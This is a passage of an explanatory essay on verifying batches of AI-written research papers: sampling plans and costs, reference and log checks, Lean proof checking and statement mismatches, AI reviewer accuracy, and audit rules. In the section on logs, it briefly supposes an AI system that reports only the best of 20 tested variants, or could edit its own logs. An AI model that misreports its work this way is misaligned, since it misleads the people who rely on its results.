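The next step is to search for the same cause elsewhere. Under American laboratory rules, when a patient has a current high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must review all that patient's available negative smears from the previous five years, and must issue an amended report if a discrepancy affects current care. For laboratory tests in general, when a control sample gives an unacceptable result, the eCFR requires the laboratory to evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run. For a batch of papers, the equivalent is to find when someone last verified that the cause was absent and check everything the system has written since then, which may include earlier batches the signer has already signed for.

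If the cause of the flaw can be traced, the AI's operators can correct every affected paper. The signer should then treat the corrected batch as new and draw a new random sample from it, since the corrections may have introduced other errors. If the flaw seems to be isolated, the signer still counts it and continues the staged test. If nobody can search for the cause, the signer should recheck the whole batch for the flaw or send the batch back.

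The signer should limit the number of new samples in advance. If a batch has a 5 percent error rate, the chance that at least one of three separate 60-item samples contains no errors is about 13 percent.

### A costed plan for 700 papers

The following example plan combines four of the changes and aims to show that at most 5 percent of the ordinary papers are flawed. It assumes that each reading takes a day, each seeded error takes half a day to plant, and a reader-day costs $1,000.

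| Step | Reader-days |
|---|---|
| Close the batch, define a flaw and map which papers rely on which | 5 |
| Have two people read each of the 20 papers that others rely on most | 40 |
| Read 15 papers that an AI grader or the signer finds suspicious | 15 |
| Plant and read 20 seeded errors | 30 |
| Read a random sample of the other 665 papers, if no flaw turns up | 131 |
| Trace causes and search for repeats | 15 |
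| Total | 236 |

The cost is $236,000 plus the AI grader's computing, compared with $700,000 to read every paper once and $60,000 for the original 60. The AI's grades are used only to pick suspicious papers, because prediction-powered inference would add little at such a low error rate.

The figure of 131 assumes that readers notice 16 of the 20 planted errors. That gives a d of 80 percent, with a lower limit of 56 percent, which the staged test uses. If readers find no flaws in the random sample, the signer can say with at least 92.5 percent confidence that at most 33 of the 665 ordinary papers are flawed, provided that real flaws are as easy to notice as the planted ones.

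Sixteen out of 20 would be a very good result, given how few errors most experts found in the experiments with medical papers and published code. The first 60 readings should therefore mix the 20 seeded papers with 40 from the random sample, and the signer should then count the seeds that readers noticed. If readers noticed only 8, the lower limit for d is 19 percent, the random sample would need nearly 400 clean papers, and the whole plan would take about 500 days. It would make more sense to stop and improve the reading, by giving readers the code and logs or by hiring specialists, and then test the readers again with new seeds.

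Even a good batch may need a second stage. If 1 percent of the papers are flawed and readers notice 80 percent of flaws, 131 readings have only about a 35 percent chance of turning up no flaws. After one isolated flaw, the test requires 203 readings in total, which brings the plan to 308 days and $308,000. The batch has about a 56 percent chance of passing by then, so a signer who can't pay for more than 203 random readings would turn away nearly half the batches that are 99 percent sound.

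## Checking every item by machine

Reading takes up most of the 236 days in that plan, and a program could test all 700 papers for some flaws in far less time. A whole-batch check is a mechanical test applied to every item, such as rerunning each paper's code. It leaves no sampling risk for the property it tests, because it tests every paper. The PCAOB's case for sampling depends on how much work it takes to examine everything, so a whole-batch check that takes little work weakens that case. How much reading the check saves depends on what passing it shows about a paper.

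### References, reruns and logs

A program can look up each reference to confirm that a publication with those details exists. If each of the 700 papers has 40 references, that makes 28,000 lookups. If the program fails to match 1 percent of the real references, someone has to check about 280 false alarms by hand, which takes a few days. A signer who does this can vouch that every reference in the batch exists, but not that each one supports the sentence that cites it.

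Rerunning the code establishes only that it still produces the number in the paper, which faulty code can do too.

Tracing a claim to a log shows that a run took place and gave the reported result, provided that the AI system writing the paper couldn't edit the log. It doesn't show that the run was a fair test, or that the paper mentions the other runs. Suppose a system tries 20 variants of a method, none of which has any real effect, and reports only the best. If the tests are independent, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one variant passes the usual 5 percent significance test by luck, and the number in the paper would still match the log.

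All three checks compare a paper with a record. A proof in Lean is different because the computer checks the reasoning itself.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematician using Lean writes the definitions, the statement of a theorem and the proof as code. A program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and a few basic axioms. An author can fill a gap with the word "sorry", and Lean will still compile the file. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a central theorem can depend on such a gap through another result it uses, so the person checking has to look for gaps in everything the proof relies on. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which reveals gaps and any extra assumptions the author has added.

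The kernel can't tell whether the statement is the one the author meant to prove. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, illustrate this with a school inequality. For any two numbers a and b that are not negative,

√(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2

Suppose an AI system writes a Lean version that requires a and b to be at least 1. The proof compiles, but the theorem no longer covers a = 0.5. A version can also allow too many cases. Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so someone can prove a version that allows a = 10 and b = −1. The left side is then 0 and the right side is 4.5. The inequality holds in Lean, but only because of a convention that a reader of the paper wouldn't expect.

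### The statement, the theorem and the achievement

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the statement encoded in Lean, the theorem published in the manuscript, and the achievement advertised to the public. Lean's kernel checks only the proof of the encoded statement. People have to judge whether that statement matches the published theorem and whether the theorem amounts to the advertised achievement.

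The statement a machine checks can be narrower than the claim. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a collaborative project that aims to multiply whole numbers faster than the best known method. The project's website marked five of its ten parts as proved. Three of the five established the full claim, while the other two covered only fixed numerical cases.

Even when a theorem is stated faithfully in Lean, the Lean proof can compile although the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean file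 compiled might conclude that the written argument was right.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the manuscript requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. For another estimate, the Lean version has a different bound and a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but a mathematician who borrows the four-derivative estimate for a new paper would be using a result that the cited Lean theorem doesn't establish. A signer can therefore rely on Lean when attesting that a theorem is true, but needs other evidence to attest that the paper is sound.

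Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim concerns the hardest possible cases, so a signer can't infer much from it about how much effort it takes to compare an ordinary theorem with its Lean version.

A proof checker can verify a theorem, but it cannot detect whether earlier work was properly credited or whether the result is important. One of the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 settled a question about infinite groups known as the soficity problem. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's first press release seemed to overlook two recent papers by mathematicians that had made important progress on the problem, although OpenAI's own paper tried to credit them. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician quoted in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*,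 points out that the proof checker Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 is 35, even though this result is of no interest.

### How many of OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs

Published figures for the share of OpenAI's October 2026 release that was checked by machine range from 22 to 45 percent. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of roughly 42 percent of the main results. In November, the Xena blog put the share at about 45 percent. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026), a French news article, counted 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 percent.

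Most of the difference probably arises because the sources divide by different totals. The French count of 162 is 43.5 percent of the release's 372 families of results, which falls between the two higher figures of 42 and 45 percent. If 45 percent applied to all 722 manuscripts, about 325 would have Lean proofs, twice the French count. The smaller gap between 42 and 45 percent is about 11 families. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so the later figure may include some of these.

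A signer who vouches for manuscripts should use the lowest figure. If the invented batch had the same share, 157 of its 700 papers would have a Lean proof of their main result and 543 would not. If the signer accepts the 157, draws all 60 readings from the other 543, and a perfect reader finds no flaws, as many as 24 of those 543 could still be flawed, compared with 32 when the signer samples the whole batch. That is a useful gain, but it still leaves 483 papers that neither a reader nor a proof checker has checked.

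### Reading statements instead of proofs

Where a Lean proof exists, there is much less to read. Mickus and Petkevičius explain that once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, nobody needs to check the smaller results inside it. Even an odd one can't make a faithful main statement false. The signer's readers need only check the main statement and the definitions it depends on.

For OpenAI's ten August results, this leaves twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that lists each condition of a Lean theorem next to the matching assumption in the paper. The author can then confirm the match without reading the proof, which in one case ran to about 26,000 lines of code. Skipping the proofs also spares readers some clutter, which Aryal found in many of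 OpenAI's. About 40 percent of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

The best demonstration so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. Its 17 million lines of Lean are far more than anyone could read. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled without errors that day and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

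That confidence also required the formal statement to be correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The main theorem of a new paper usually has no vetted formal version, so someone has to compare the Lean statement with the paper, and mistakes get in at this step.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates whole papers into Lean. Four experts compared 494 of the translated statements with the 20 source papers and judged 473 (95.7 percent) faithful. The other 21 all came from projects that compiled with no gaps. Statements written by people can also be wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people translated and reviewed by hand, and AI audits then found translation mistakes in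 11 of them. Another collection, of 3,604 statements, has needed 511 corrections.

### Which premises come back

Theorem statements are short, so a signer can check many more of them than papers. Suppose all 700 papers had a Lean proof of their main theorem, and comparing each theorem with its Lean version took an hour. Checking all 700 would take about 88 eight-hour days. In 60 days, the signer could check a random 480. If all of those Lean versions were faithful, the signer could be 95 percent confident that at most two of the 700 were unfaithful.

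With a good proof checker, vouching for the proofs no longer requires the five premises. The kernel checks each proof afresh, so it doesn't matter whether the AI system's error rate has changed since the last batch. But vouching for the statements still requires four of the premises.

If the signer reads only some of the statements, premise 1 matters again, because it assumes that a small share of wrong statements does tolerable harm. Premise 3 matters again because many statements can depend on one definition. In the multiplication project, for example, Mickus and Petkevičius had to check the shared definition of a computing machine, since an error in it could have undermined every result that used it. Premise 4 matters again because Lean has traps that a mathematician used to ordinary papers would not expect, such as how it handles the square root of a negative number.

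Premise 5, that readers recognise an error when they see it, may be the hardest to defend. People had already reviewed and passed the 11 faulty Annals statements. If the signer's readers notice only half of the wrong statements, a check of 480 statements that finds no errors could still leave up to seven wrong ones, rather than two.

AI models can help with this comparison, but their verdicts vary. Mickus and Petkevičius cite tests of LeanTrail, the auditing tool described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that a Lean statement matched the paper's theorem, it was wrong 17.9 percent of the time because the Lean statement was weaker. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4 percent of the theorems that had a faithful Lean version. Missing a faithful version is much safer for a signer, because it leads to extra reading rather than a false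 attestation.

### AI reviewers from 2025 to 2026

For the 543 papers without a Lean proof, the closest thing to a whole-batch check is an AI reviewer that reads every paper for mistakes. Early results were poor. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten model configurations on SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged and that were serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors, and the next best found 10.1 percent.

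Only 6.1 percent of the problems o3 reported, about one in 16, matched a known error. Son and colleagues counted the rest as false alarms, although a few may have been real errors that nobody had noticed. These results are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced the ones tested.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers between March and June 2026. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the eleven reviewers found 93. Litvak also cites a similar test by a University of Chicago group across eight subject areas, in which the best system found 71.6 percent of the errors.

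The rise from 21 to 71 percent reflects both better models and a different set of errors. Son and colleagues used real mistakes from ten fields, many of them in equations or duplicated images, while Litvak planted errors in papers from a single field. The difficulty of planted errors also depends partly on how the researcher chooses to make them. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, and the test became harder only after Litvak began deleting information as well as inserting mistakes.

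All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the plan made before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure. Without these, readers can't tell whether the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. Unlike an inserted mistake, a deletion leaves nothing on the page to notice, so a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain.

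Reviewing a paper with GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents, so reviewing all 700 would cost around $210. But the model made 512 comments on the ten papers, and at that rate it would make nearly 36,000 on the batch. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 370 working days, longer than the whole sampling plan would take. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were valid, so it's hard to judge how much of that time would be wasted on false alarms.

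The audit of the Annals statements used newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and is more encouraging. Besides the 11 translation mistakes, it found seven published theorems that were false as printed because of a missing assumption, usually a trivial one. Those are omissions, but unlike a missing disclosure in a psychology paper, a missing assumption in mathematics can be detected through a counterexample.

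### Why an AI reviewer cannot replace the random sample

Suppose 60 of the 700 papers are flawed, 40 because of a visible mistake and 20 because they leave out something important. An AI reviewer that detects 95 percent of the mistakes and none of the omissions will catch 38 flawed papers. Correcting these leaves 22 flawed papers, 20 of which have omissions the reviewer can't detect. Running it again won't help. In Litvak's test, repeating the same model three times turned up no further errors. Adding a second model helps only if it catches flaws the first one misses, and models often miss the same ones.

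The signer couldn't learn from the machine reviewer's output that 20 such papers remain, but might learn it from a random sample read by people. If an expert notices half of the omissions, reading 60 papers gives a nearly 60 percent chance of finding at least one, which would show the signer what to search for in the rest. This assumes that the expert is better than the machine at noticing omissions, which Litvak expects of a careful reviewer but didn't test.

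Reading a random sample of sixty papers also lets experts put a bound on how common each kind of flaw they can recognise is, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. A clean report from an AI reviewer on 700 papers gives no such bound for flaws the reviewer can't detect. The AI reviewer can still make the sample more useful, either by removing common errors first or by supplying grades that the experts' grades then correct.

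### How auditors treat tests of whole accounts

Auditors already have software that can test every transaction in an account. The PCAOB calls this technology-assisted analysis, and its amendments on it apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), auditors have used the software to test every item in a population and to select items to investigate, most often in areas such as revenue and inventory.

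The board's standards already let an auditor test specific items, a representative sample or everything. They explained how to evaluate a sample but not what to do about items flagged in a test of the whole population. The amendments set out what the auditor should consider when investigating those items. An auditor who uses one test for two purposes, such as finding risks and gathering evidence about them, must also make sure it achieves both.

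The board is concerned that auditors could run impressive software and still lack enough evidence for their opinion. The amendments therefore make auditors responsible for evaluating the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to them, and emphasise the importance of controls over information technology. If delivery records are unreliable, a program that matches every invoice to one doesn't provide reliable evidence. The same applies to tracing every claim in 700 papers to a log that may itself be wrong.

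These rules keep sampling as one of the three options. They also suggest that a signer who checks the whole batch by machine should decide beforehand what counts as an alarm, investigate the alarms, and find out where the records came from.

### Whether machine checks will make sampling obsolete

Mathematicians have the best reasons to be optimistic about machine checking. The Simons Foundation describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics: nobody can verify every result they use, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust. With a Lean proof, they can build on a result wherever it appeared, even if an AI system wrote the proof. Kontorovich predicts that within a few generations Lean will be as common in mathematics as LaTeX, the standard software for typesetting papers. The Riemann hypothesis proof supports this optimism, since checking a random sample of its 17 million lines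 would have been far less convincing than checking them all.

The optimists are largely right about theorems. If a batch consists of theorems with Lean proofs, its signer could read every statement instead of sampling the proofs. AI systems are making progress on the two remaining tasks, which are getting Lean proofs for the rest of the papers and improving the comparison of statements.

The case is much weaker for other research. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that formal deduction usually can't settle whether a scientific claim is valid. In physics, somebody has to judge whether the assumptions of a model suit the problem, and in biology whether the evidence supports the proposed mechanism. Lean could verify every equation in a model of an epidemic without showing that people behave as the model assumes. The claims a machine can't check may also need checking most, since interpretive statements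 were the least accurate kind in the Kosmos reports.

AI reviewers might eventually judge such claims better than people do, but the signer would still need evidence that they had reached that level. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reviewer misses no more than 5 percent of flaws, the signer must test it on at least 59 known flaws, and it has to catch every one. Those flaws should resemble the ones in the batch, and the surest way to find out what flaws the batch contains is to have experts read a random sample of its papers.
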